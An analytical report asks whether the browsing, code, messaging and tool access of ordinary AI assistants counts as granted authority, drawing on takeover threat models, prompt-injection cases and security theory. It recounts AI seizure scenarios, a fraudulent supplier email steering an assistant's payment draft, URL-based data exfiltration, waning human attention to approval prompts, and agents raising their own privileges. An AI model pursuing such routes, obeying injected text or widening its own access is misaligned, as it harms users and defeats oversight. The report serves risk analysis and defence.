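# Whether the access given to ordinary AI assistants already counts as granted authority

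## What is claimed, and the dispute behind it

An AI assistant is a general-purpose product, such as a chatbot or a coding helper, that people use for everyday work. Most assistants now have four kinds of access to the world. Internet access lets an assistant search the web and open pages. Code execution lets it write and run programs, on the provider's servers or the user's own machine. Contact with users means that people read what it writes, answer it and often act on it. Tool integrations are software connections that let it read from or act in other services, such as a mailbox, calendar or company database.

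An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions. Vatsa (2026), in *When AI Agents Go Rogue*, describes a move from systems that answer questions to systems that act. A single product often does both. A chatbot is answering a question when it lists the trains to Lyon, but it works as an agent when its user tells it to arrange the trip and it compares fares, fills in the booking form and puts the dates in a calendar.

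These kinds of access matter to a dispute about how AI could endanger humanity as a whole. This report calls the two sides the grant view and the seizure view. On the grant view, an AI system becomes dangerous on that scale only if humans give it authority, meaning recognised standing to decide a matter on behalf of others. On the seizure view, a capable enough system could start from a modest position and gain control that nobody with the right to grant it had agreed to grant.

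Stories in which an AI seizes power usually begin with a system that can browse, send mail or run code. Defenders of the grant view reply that humans gave it those abilities. When such access was rare, this reply pointed to a decision that somebody would have to make. Companies now offer assistants with this access to anyone who signs up, so the reply applies to nearly every deployment, and it no longer obviously identifies a dangerous choice.

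### The grant view

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave an early, blunt version in 2018. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots. But why do we think they'll turn on us?* he wrote that a machine with a will to power would, without human cooperation, remain "an impotent brain in a vat". He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, in which an AI that designs a faster chip for itself still needs a fabrication plant, a great deal of energy and materials from all over the world to make it. Pinker also thought it absurd that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would give it control without first testing how it works.

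Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the idea further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe a causal chain in which rising capability may give AI systems more power, meaning the ability to modify their environment, and more power may lead to a loss of control. In their account, people who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about breaking the link from capability to power, so they focus on alignment, the attempt to make powerful systems act in line with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may rise indefinitely and instead want to stop capability from turning into power.

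Narayanan and Kapoor expect the ordinary caution of organisations to do much to keep unreliable AI away from consequential decisions. They argue that a system will have to perform reliably where less is at stake long before anyone gives it access to such decisions. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal, its owners shut it down and redesign it, and it never gets access to anything important. The essay does not consider military AI, and it does not rule out that an agent might escape and copy itself. Narayanan and Kapoor treat escape as a misalignment risk, and they call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero.

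Timothy B. Lee (2025) applies this view in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, advising people not to cede much power to agents in the first place and to let them do routine tasks while people make the higher-level decisions. He is addressing a gradual handover through delegation, not a scenario in which one system rapidly outgrows everyone else, which he does not believe in. His own experience shows how small a grant of power can be. While testing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, he grew tired of approving commands he often did not understand and gave it blanket permission to run many common ones.

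### The seizure view

Holders of the seizure view think that how much access a system is given matters little if the system is capable enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, listed 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI with broad abilities at or above the human level), to be lethal. The scenario he usually gives starts with a system that gets onto the internet. It emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the deliveries in a beaker. The proteins form a first microscopic factory, which builds machines that need no human infrastructure. This scenario meets Pinker's condition of human cooperation, but the helper agreed only to mix some proteins.

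In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that any medium-bandwidth channel of influence would be enough access for a sufficiently powerful mind, and that a system much smarter than people would probably need only to produce outputs that humans look at. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of positions, quotes a similar remark that an AI which understood people perfectly would know exactly which words to use, so letting it send emails or write tweets would already give it vast power. The survey also reports that this school regards switching on a superintelligent AI before solving alignment as irreversible. On that view, the decisive human choice is to build and run the system, which may happen well before anyone considers giving it a job. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, do not expect AI to become meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against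 their own interests.

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He has more recently described the path as a series of resources. In a current case discussed in The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the resource is internet access. Energy or computing power might come next, and in Soares's worst case the system would enlist humans who trust AI agents to help it escape or replicate. "We're not there yet," he told the paper, "but that's the trajectory we're on."

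Carlsmith (2021) takes the risk of AI seizing power seriously but does not think seizure would be easy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to above 10 percent. He stresses that getting power is much harder than seeking it, because a system would need money, computing power, human labour and some way to stay hidden, and it would meet opposition. His account of deployment allows for both granted and seized power. He defines deployment as the point where a system moves from the laboratory into a position of real-world influence. It often happens through many individual decisions, each of which gives the system somewhat more influence. But a system that its developers meant to contain might also gain influence by breaking out, which Carlsmith calls "unintentional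 deployment".

He uses a contractor named Bob to illustrate the difference that capability makes. An employer who hires Bob pays him and keeps him away from the company bank account, which is normally enough protection even if Bob cares only about himself. If Bob were a much better hacker, he might get into the account anyway, and the employer might not know. Everyone in the example agrees about what the employer granted, but the two views differ over how long the limits of that grant would also limit what Bob can do.

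Scale complicates the picture further. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares two quantities over time, the consequential capabilities of AI systems and the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to monitor, constrain and interrupt them. In symbols the gap is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

and it widens whenever capability grows faster than control. A widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate. Control can become inadequate, though, without any system that surpasses humans across the board, since fairly limited systems are hard to control once they run at sufficient scale or connect to consequential decisions.

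### Decisive strategic advantage and the first critical try

A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which an AI system, or a group of them, would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried. Carlsmith credits the notion to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The definition doesn't address whether the system would try. It also doesn't require a single ruler, since humans could lose power to many competing systems. The advantage is relative to the world's defenses, so a system that would win against a poorly defended world might fail against a well-defended one. A system that already runs factories or payment networks also starts closer to such an advantage than one that answers questions about recipes. A system could therefore, in principle, reach this position through its own capability, through what people have handed it, or through a mixture of both.

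The first critical try is the first occasion on which a failure could not be corrected. Yudkowsky defines it as the first time people operate an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, where a system with the wrong aims would kill everyone. He accepts that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but he worries that the lessons may not carry over. If there is a moment when some AI first holds a decisive strategic advantage, the first critical try is most naturally placed there, because from then on safety depends on what the system chooses to do and no longer on what it is unable to do. The definition doesn't settle how likely failure is, or whether anyone would recognise the moment when it came. The second question matters to the dispute because, on the grant view, humans choose the moment themselves.

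Yudkowsky follows his definition with five examples, which also appear in the edited version of the text on MIRI's website. The examples differ in what the system can do and in what humans have authorised.

| Case | What the system is smart enough to do | What humans have authorised |
|---|---|---|
| a | Build a nanosystem (machinery at the molecular scale) | Building the nanosystem, explicitly |
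| b | Build a nanosystem, get onto the internet and pay a person to put the ingredients together | Not the internet access |
| c | Get onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on the machines it can hack | Not the internet access |
| d | Treat humans as machinery that it can manipulate | Perhaps a two-way channel with humans, perhaps not |
| e | Improve itself until it can do b or d | Not specified |

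In case a, people tell a system to do something enormous and it does it with the wrong aims, which is the danger the grant view is about. Cases b and c are seizures. Case d covers "any authorized or unauthorized" channel, so it belongs on the list however the system gained contact with people. The distinction between what humans grant and what a system takes was already present in 2022, in a list that included both. Yudkowsky could put them together because he defines the critical moment by how capable the system is.

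Yudkowsky's list, published about half a year before ChatGPT came out, is also out of date on internet access. In cases b and c, the system has to obtain that access without authorisation, but an ordinary assistant now has it from the start or gets it when a user changes a setting.

### The argument in five steps

The reasoning that leads from this change to a conclusion about the whole dispute runs as follows.

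1. Danger requires a grant. An AI system can threaten humanity only if humans first give it authority. This is the grant view in its bare form, and it is stronger than what most of its sympathisers write. Pinker comes nearest to it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the passage from capability to power is the right place to intervene, and Lee that people would be wise to give little away.

2. A seizure could start from ordinary access. A capable enough system could begin with a browser, a place to run code, people who read its messages or a connected mail account, and build from there to a decisive strategic advantage. At no point would anyone entitled to do so have agreed to its having control.

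3. Humans supplied that access. A defender of step 1 can therefore reply that the story in step 2 is no counterexample, because it too begins with a grant. The grant in this reply is one of access, whereas step 1 speaks of authority. Even people on the seizure side say that humans will be generous: Soares told The Spectator that some would "gleefully" give an AI the tools it needs.

4. Nearly every deployment supplies it. Browsing, code execution, contact with users and tool integrations are what make an assistant worth having. If supplying them counts as the grant that danger requires, then humans have already made that grant, many times over, for systems that nobody regards as holding authority over anything.

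5. The distinction is empty. A condition that almost all deployments satisfy cannot separate the dangerous ones from the rest, much as the presence of oxygen in every burnt building does not help a fire inspector to predict the next fire. "Humans granted it" and "the system seized it" would then be two descriptions of the same events.

If step 5 were true, the grant view would be much less reassuring. Its central claim could still be true, since every catastrophe would begin with something humans had given. But humans would already have given it, so there would be no later handover at which they could look at the test results and decline. The first critical try might come with a routine update, when a company puts a more capable model into a product that already has a browser and access to a few million mailboxes.

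The seizure view would also become narrower if ordinary access counted as granted authority. Its proponents treat takeover without permission as a separate hazard from trusting machines with too much. That hazard would then arise only in the rare case of a system that starts with no access at all, and in practice the proponents would be warning about deployment.

Blame would also shift, because a developer could answer any complaint by pointing out that the user had approved the access. A person who connects a calendar to a chatbot would have granted authority in the same sense as a government that puts an AI in charge of its power grid. Investigators who found that an agent had gone far beyond its task would have trouble calling its actions unauthorized. A law that forbade companies to give AI systems authority over critical matters would, if read broadly, ban nearly every assistant on the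 market, while a narrower reading would not cover the seizures in step 2. Legislators would have to regulate how capable the models are, or which kinds of access they get, without relying on the word "authority".

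## What the four kinds of access let an assistant do

According to step 4 of the argument, nearly every deployment supplies the access from which a seizure could start. What that access lets an assistant do depends on the variant. Internet access, for example, includes both looking up a train time in a search index and working in a browser where the user is logged in to a bank.

For example, a bookkeeper at a twenty-person building firm might use an assistant for the firm's invoices. The assistant reads the invoice mailbox, looks things up in a browser, runs code to compare invoices with orders, and drafts payments through a connection to the firm's bank. It can't release a payment; the bookkeeper checks each draft and presses a button to release it. The mail connection can also send messages, but the bookkeeper has switched that function off.

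### From text to action

A language model produces text, so other software has to carry out whatever it proposes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The host, which is the program that runs the model, shows it a list of tools with a description of each. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs. The host executes the call and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its next call or its answer.

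Suppose the bookkeeper asks whether the firm has paid its timber supplier. The model writes a call to search_threads, one of the mail functions in Anthropic's *Gmail*, that includes the supplier's name. The host passes the call to Google with a token, a digital key that Google issued when the bookkeeper connected the account. Google returns the matching messages, and nothing in the mailbox changes.

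Google can tell from the token whose account is in use, but not whether the bookkeeper wanted this search. Surapani and colleagues trace a security gap to this arrangement. The model that picks the action, the user who asked for the task, the host that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties. But every call passes through the host, so a person or an automatic check can stop it there before it takes effect.

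Many hosts connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that appeared in November 2024. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains that an MCP server is a program that publishes a set of tools, which any compatible agent can find and use. A company can therefore make its product available to most of the large assistants by writing one server.

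### Internet access

The most limited kind of access is a search of stored results. The model writes a query, and a search provider returns extracts from pages it copied earlier. The search doesn't visit the websites or need the user's login, and it changes nothing outside except for adding an entry to the provider's logs.

In live reading, the model writes a web address and the host fetches the page. The address can carry information, so a request to read a page can also send data out. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, reports that security researchers found such attacks on Comet, the search company Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. The attacks used web addresses to extract data from services the user had connected.

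Submitting a form goes further, because it changes something on another party's system. The model specifies what to type and which button to click, and browser software carries this out. ChatGPT Agent, the agent inside OpenAI's chatbot, works in a virtual browser that OpenAI hosts and asks the user for approval at sensitive points such as a checkout. Comet goes ahead once the user has given it a task. According to Staufer and colleagues, its users cannot easily step in until it has finished.

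The widest variant is a browser in which the user is already logged in. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes an extension that lets Claude, the company's general-purpose assistant, see the current page, click links, type and fill out forms with the user's existing logins. If the bookkeeper is logged in to the tax office's website, the assistant's clicks there have the same effect as the bookkeeper's own. The user can set the extension to ask for approval of each action, have an automatic check review each action, or skip approvals altogether.

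Website owners often cannot tell that an agent is visiting, though its user may be able to watch the browser window, so they often have no practical way to treat agents differently from customers. Of the 30 agents in the Index, only seven publish stable identifying details that a website can verify, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. ChatGPT Agent is the only one that signs its requests cryptographically. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

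### Code execution

When the bookkeeper asks for a spreadsheet of overdue invoices, the model writes a short program and the host runs it. According to Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, the program runs in a container, an isolated computing environment that is on Anthropic's servers and is not shared between users. The program needs none of the bookkeeper's credentials. It changes files inside the container, and the bookkeeper downloads the result. The bookkeeper can read a summary of what the assistant is doing and stop it at any time.

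A container is more useful if the program can download packages, which are ready-made software written by other people. The approved sources for Claude include the main package collections for Python and JavaScript and the code-sharing site GitHub. Each download brings a stranger's code into the container and sends a request out of it. Company administrators can cut the container off from the network or add specific domains. They can also open nearly the whole internet to it, which Anthropic calls the riskiest option.

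Coding agents usually run on the user's own computer. The model writes a shell command, a line of text that tells the operating system what to do, and the host runs it with the user's own rights. Claude Code has a sandbox, a boundary that limits what such commands can touch, but Anthropic leaves it off by default. Even with the sandbox on, file-editing tools and MCP servers run outside it. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff that, without further settings, a command can reach protected data and authentication keys stored on the computer. Those keys matter more than most files because they give access to other systems.

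The number of tools a product has is a poor guide to what it can do. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and finds that they have from one to more than 109 built-in tools. The agent with one tool has a shell, which can start any program on the machine, so it may be able to do more than an agent with a dozen narrow tools.

### Contact with people

The simplest kind of access is the ability to reply to the user. A reply needs no tool call or credentials, because the host displays the text. Nobody approves it beforehand, and any effect depends on what the reader does next. If the assistant writes that an invoice is a duplicate and the bookkeeper believes it, the supplier does not get paid. This is the channel Yudkowsky had in mind when he wrote that outputs humans look at would probably be enough access.

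To send a message to an outsider, the model writes the recipient and the text into a call to a sending function, the host passes it to the mail service with the user's token, and the message arrives under the user's name. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that Claude asks for approval by default before it sends, replies to or forwards a message. Owners of company accounts decide whether their staff may let these actions run without asking each time. A later version limits the default to sessions outside "Auto mode", a setting in which an automatic check replaces the prompt to the user. TechRadar reported that many users replied to the announcement of the sending function with worries about an AI sending mail they had not seen.

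The recipient of a message has even less evidence than a website owner that an AI is involved. In the Index, 21 of the 30 agents have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI systems. The bookkeeper's supplier would see a polite question from the usual address about a delivery note.

A message can also commit an organisation. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework from Singapore's government technology agency, treats official communication as a separate category. This category covers statements that an agent publishes to customers, regulators, courts or the press on an organisation's behalf and without human oversight. The software may be the same as for a private email, but the recipients are entitled to rely on these statements.

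### Tool integrations

A tool integration can give an assistant access to almost any online service, so what the assistant can do depends on the functions the integration includes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sorts what an agent may do into three tiers: reading or advising, creating or modifying content, and carrying out full transactions. It separately scores how many systems the agent reaches and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions.

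Read-only functions copy information into the assistant's working text and leave the service unchanged. Claude's connection to Google Drive mirrors the user's access rights, so it cannot open a file that the user couldn't open. This restricts the assistant much more when the user is a new employee than when the user is the head of finance.

Write functions change records, and some of the changes remain in effect after the task is over. For example, the Gmail connection includes a function called create_filter, which creates a standing rule for incoming mail, such as moving everything from one sender to a folder. A single call therefore affects future messages, and the bookkeeper would have to look in the mailbox settings to notice the filter.

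A payment function lets an assistant draft or send payments. For the bookkeeper's assistant, the model writes the payee, account number, amount and reference, and the host sends these to the bank with the firm's credentials, where they are stored as a draft. If the connection included the right to release payments, the same four inputs would be enough to send the money, and getting it back would depend on the bank and the recipient.

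Administrative functions change what other people and programs may do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of a widely used server for Google's office software that can manage permissions in a company's workspace as well as send email. An agent that can manage permissions could change the limits on its own access or someone else's.

Approval can also come long before the action. HubSpot, a maker of sales and marketing software, lets companies build agents that start automatically when a record changes. An employee decides during set-up which actions need approval. Actions need approval by default, but these agents can run in the background without it.

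The table compares the variants. The last column describes common settings in 2025 and 2026, which users and administrators can often change.

| Variant | Outside effect | Reversibility | Usual human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet: stored search results | Almost none | Nothing to undo | None |
| Internet: live reading | The site receives a visit and whatever the address contains | Nobody can recall information already sent | Often none; some coding agents ask |
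| Internet: form submission | An order, booking or message on another party's system | Depends on the site | Often only for logins and payments |
| Internet: browser logged in as the user | Whatever the user could do on those sites | Depends on the action | Each action, an automatic check or none, depending on the setting |
| Code: isolated container | None until the user takes out the result | Easy; the user can discard the files | None for each run |
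| Code: container with downloads | Requests to outside servers | Easy inside the container, not for data sent out | None for each run; the user or administrator sets the network access |
| Code: user's own computer | Changes to files, programs and any service whose keys are on the machine | Partial, with backups | Each command or an automatic check |
| Contact: reply to the user | Whatever the user does because of it | A correction may come in time | None |
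| Contact: message to an outsider | The recipient learns or does something | None once the message has arrived | Before sending, except in automatic modes |
| Tools: read-only | None in the service itself | Nothing to undo in the service | When the user connects the account |
| Tools: write | Changed records, files or rules | Often possible if someone notices | Each action, an automatic check or approval at set-up |
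| Tools: payment | Money moves | Difficult | Often before the payment goes out |
| Tools: administration | Other people or programs gain or lose access | The setting can go back, but not what happened meanwhile | Depends on the organisation |

### What the kinds allow in combination

The bookkeeper's assistant can open invoices and describe them if it has access only to the mailbox, or add up figures the bookkeeper pastes in if it can only run code. With both, it can open a year of attachments, extract every line and find a supplier who billed the same delivery twice. This is a large part of why people connect their accounts.

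The same pair creates a way for information to leak. Anyone can email the firm, so the assistant reads strangers' text alongside confidential records. A stranger can hide instructions in that text in the hope that the model will follow them, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic warns that such instructions could trick Claude into reading sensitive data from a connected source and then sending it elsewhere through the container's network access. Either kind of access alone is less risky, because a read-only mailbox gives the assistant no such way to send data out and a container without private data holds little worth stealing.

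If a company switches off the container's network access but keeps its MCP connections, data can still leave through those connections. Anthropic separates access to personal finances from the ability to run code, so after Claude has used a person's linked financial accounts in a conversation, it may no longer be able to run code there.

One kind of access can also substitute for another. Stein notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, a browser with the user's login, or code that has the right token. Disconnecting the Drive tool leaves the other two routes open. Mail and browser access are especially powerful together because many websites send login codes and password links by email.

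Combining kinds of access also changes what an approval covers. Suppose an email announces that the timber supplier has a new bank account. The assistant reads the email, finds a matching notice on what appears to be the supplier's website, runs a program that updates the list of payees, and drafts the next payment to the new account. The bookkeeper sees a familiar name, the expected amount and an account number that matches the list, and approves the payment. But the assistant had already decided where the money should go, without asking anyone. If the new account is fraudulent, the bookkeeper would catch it by telephoning the supplier, but not by comparing the draft only with the updated list.

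### How common the access is

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. They left out internet browsing because it was useful for many purposes, although they recognised that it might help a system cause harm. They also regarded deployment itself as a large increase in a model's exposure to the outside world. Companies have since made much of that exposure part of the standard product.

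Claude can run code by default on every plan, including the free one, and on personal plans its container can download packages. Any user can connect Claude to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive by logging in to Google, though in a company an administrator also has to enable the connections. Anthropic and OpenAI both added a ready-made Google Calendar connection in 2025, after outside programmers published an unofficial one in December 2024.

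The Index covers 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five work mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 are platforms that companies use to automate their own processes. Twenty support MCP. All five browser agents can click, type and navigate, four agents edit files and run commands from a terminal, and eight of the 13 company platforms update customer records. Staufer and colleagues included only products that can change things on a computer and make at least three tool calls on their own, so these numbers don't measure what share of all assistants has such access. But it is standard among the best-known products, since the Index includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

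The supply of tools has grown quickly. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers created up to February 2026, about 36 times the number available in January 2025. By October 2026, *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* had extracted over 1.3 million tools, more than seven times as many as Stein.

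The kinds of tools people install have also changed. Stein divides them into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it and action tools that change something outside the model. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run arbitrary code, rose from 41 to 50 percent, and nearly all of those downloads involved action. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

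Downloads are an imperfect measure because they count installations, not uses, and leave out the ready-made connections inside chatbots. They also come mostly from software developers, and about 90 percent were of servers for software and other IT work. Stein also found that most action tools support work of medium consequence, such as systems administration, and that tools for high-stakes work are fairly rare outside finance. For example, a medical tool might process images but not authorise prescriptions.

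Usage data from Anthropic are consistent with this. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls made by its business customers' agents. Only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and almost half were for software engineering. The sample counts individual calls, so a long coding session weighs far more than one bank transfer. A small share of a very large number of calls can also still be many irreversible actions.

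Step 4 is therefore true of access in general, but much less so of the variants in the lower rows of the table. Almost everyone with an assistant has given it search and a place to run code, but far fewer have given one the power to release payments or change other people's permissions. Someone who says that humans have already supplied the access for a seizure needs to specify which access it would start from, because the common kind is often not the powerful kind.

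### How often people approve single actions

Product design already limits how often the question comes up. In the Index, three coding agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, and four browser agents ask only at risky steps such as logins and payments. Five agents have a mode for watching critical actions live. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that act on their own do not.

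Companies that build agents for their own use have tended to limit how much they do without human intervention. In a survey of practitioners that Stein cites, 68 percent of those deploying agents typically allowed at most ten steps before a human intervened. A ten-step limit would still have let the bookkeeper's assistant get from the email about a new bank account to the draft payment, which took only four steps.

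In Anthropic's sample of tool calls from early 2026, 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. The 73 percent figure is an upper limit, because the classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Humans were involved in 87 percent of the calls for the simplest tasks but only 67 percent for the most complex ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve every step of a long task.

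Users of Claude Code relied less on approving individual actions as they gained experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for software, where people can test the result before they release it, but less reassuring for email, because the message has already arrived by the time anyone interrupts.

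By the summer of 2026, the approval prompt looked like a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Nearly half of command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they look harder at a proposal they can understand as a whole.

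Anthropic then tested people's attention by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replacing one approval prompt with an obviously dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 percent of the time, and their rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check stopped 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be at home because they were working in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk. The low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, though, because they stayed the same throughout.

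Since August 14, 2026, the automatic check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and the agent then looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. The coding tool Cursor has a similar system. Its maker reports that the check blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews and that users are interrupted in only about 7 percent of conversations in this mode.

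On a typical day, the bookkeeper's assistant now reads mail, opens web pages and runs code without asking for approval. The bank still holds every payment until someone presses the button. With forty draft payments in the queue on a Friday afternoon, the bookkeeper is in much the same position as the testers after their fiftieth prompt.

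## Access, permission and authority

The bookkeeper connected the assistant to the firm's mailbox and bank, so a human did give it access. Whether a human also gave it authority over the firm's payments is a separate question, but the reply in step 3 of the argument treats access and authority as the same thing. Computer security researchers drew the distinctions needed to separate them long before AI assistants existed.

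### Affordances and permissions

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research distinguish a system's affordances from its permissions. Affordances are resources or opportunities in the system's surroundings that it can use to affect the world, such as internet access or a place to run code. Permissions determine which actions the system may take through its affordances.

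Their example is a social media site. An AI system may be able to open the site and read posts but lack permission to publish any. Another may have permission to publish but no way to open the site, so the permission has no effect until someone supplies the access. The bookkeeper's assistant is like the first system, because its mail connection includes a sending function that the bookkeeper has switched off. It would be like the second if the firm's owner announced that it may answer suppliers but nobody had connected the mailbox.

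Capability is different again. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues), the earlier Apollo paper that is the source of the definition of affordance, gives the example of a trained model in storage. The model has the capability to act as a chatbot, but it can't chat with anyone until somebody loads it onto a computer. New affordances change what a system can do now, but not what it could do under ideal conditions.

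Khoo and colleagues use "affordance" and "capability" differently from the Playbook. They treat an agent's components and design as affordances, and count executing code and altering an agent's permissions as capabilities. In the Playbook's terms, a place to run code is an affordance, and the skill to write a working program is a capability.

Some affordances also lead to others. Stix and colleagues point out that a system able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges. A list of a system's current permissions can therefore understate what it could later do.

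A permission in this sense is a software setting. The bookkeeper let the assistant read the whole invoice mailbox so that it could find overdue bills. If the assistant used the same permission to compile a file on a supplier's divorce, the software would not stop it, but nobody at the firm had agreed to that use. The assistant would have permission but not authorisation, which is agreement to an action for a particular purpose.

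### Privileges and the confused deputy

Computer security vocabulary makes access and authority easy to confuse. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines authorising as granting access, and granting as authorising. On those definitions, anyone who gives a program access has authorised it, and step 3 looks much stronger.

Saltzer and Schroeder are more careful in the body of the paper. They call the release or modification of information unauthorised when it goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information, whether or not it also breaks the rules the computer enforces. An action can therefore be unauthorised even if the system allows it. They add that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

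They illustrate the purpose of permissions with an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent may also print a flight's passenger list. The airline might keep that list from reservation agents so that the right level of management reviews any police request for it. The airline has already decided who should answer the police, and the computer's settings help enforce that decision. If a programmer gave reservation agents the print function by mistake, they could produce the list, but they would have no more authority than before to decide whether the police should have it.

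Saltzer and Schroeder also stated the principle of least privilege, that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. To find out what privileges someone really has, they suggest asking whether a user called O'Hara could access a certain file in any way. This requires checking whether O'Hara can open the file now, whether O'Hara can change the list of people who may open it, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on.

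A program can also misuse a privilege that it needs. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept statistics in a file in its own directory. The company therefore gave it a licence to write to any file there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to it because of the licence, and the billing information was lost.

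According to Hardy, who published the story in 1988, the compiler acted on authority from two sources. It was meant to use its own licence to write the statistics and the user's rights to write the debugging output, but it had no way to keep the two apart. The user had no right to overwrite the billing file, but did so through the compiler, which had that right. Hardy's remedy was for the user to give the compiler a key that both identifies the output file and grants the right to write to it, so that the compiler doesn't use its general licence to write the output.

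Language models have a version of this problem that is harder to fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls them an "inherently confusable deputy". A database can keep instructions apart from data, but a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so a stranger's instructions hidden in text the model reads can work. This attack is called prompt injection. The article advises designers to assume that the worst outcome is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools.

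A fraudulent email about a supplier's new bank account could turn the bookkeeper's assistant into such a deputy. The assistant has permission to draft payments and would use it to draft one that nobody at the firm had authorised. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, say a system should stay within three limits: what the user intends, what its tools allow and what the organisation's policy permits. The draft would fall within only the limit set by the tools.

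### What a program can cause through others

Computer scientist Mark Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*, distinguishes what a program may do directly from what it can cause. In one example, a user called Bob may not write to the file that lists a computer's accounts, but Alice may, and Bob may talk to Alice. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob can change the file without having permission to write to it.

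Miller calls what Bob has in this case "authority". In this report, "authority" means recognised standing to decide, so Miller's notion will be called "reach". Bob's reach depends on how permissions are arranged and on how intermediaries such as Alice behave. If Alice starts checking what Bob sends her, his reach shrinks even though no permission has changed.

In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro used the card game Solitaire to show how far access can exceed what the user has in mind. The game needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file. On the operating systems of the time, it could do anything its user could do, including search the user's email for interesting material and sell it on eBay, without breaking any of the computer's rules. Everyone who started the game had given it that access, but it would be odd to say they had given it authority over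 their email.

Miller and Shapiro found it unclear whether "least privilege" should mean the fewest permissions or the least reach, and considered the difference enormous. The bookkeeper's assistant has few permissions at the bank, but its reach there depends largely on how carefully the bookkeeper reads drafts.

Calculating reach exactly is usually impractical, because it depends on everything that every program might do. Miller therefore works with two larger sets that are certain to contain it:

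actual reach ⊆ behaviour-based bound ⊆ permissions-only bound

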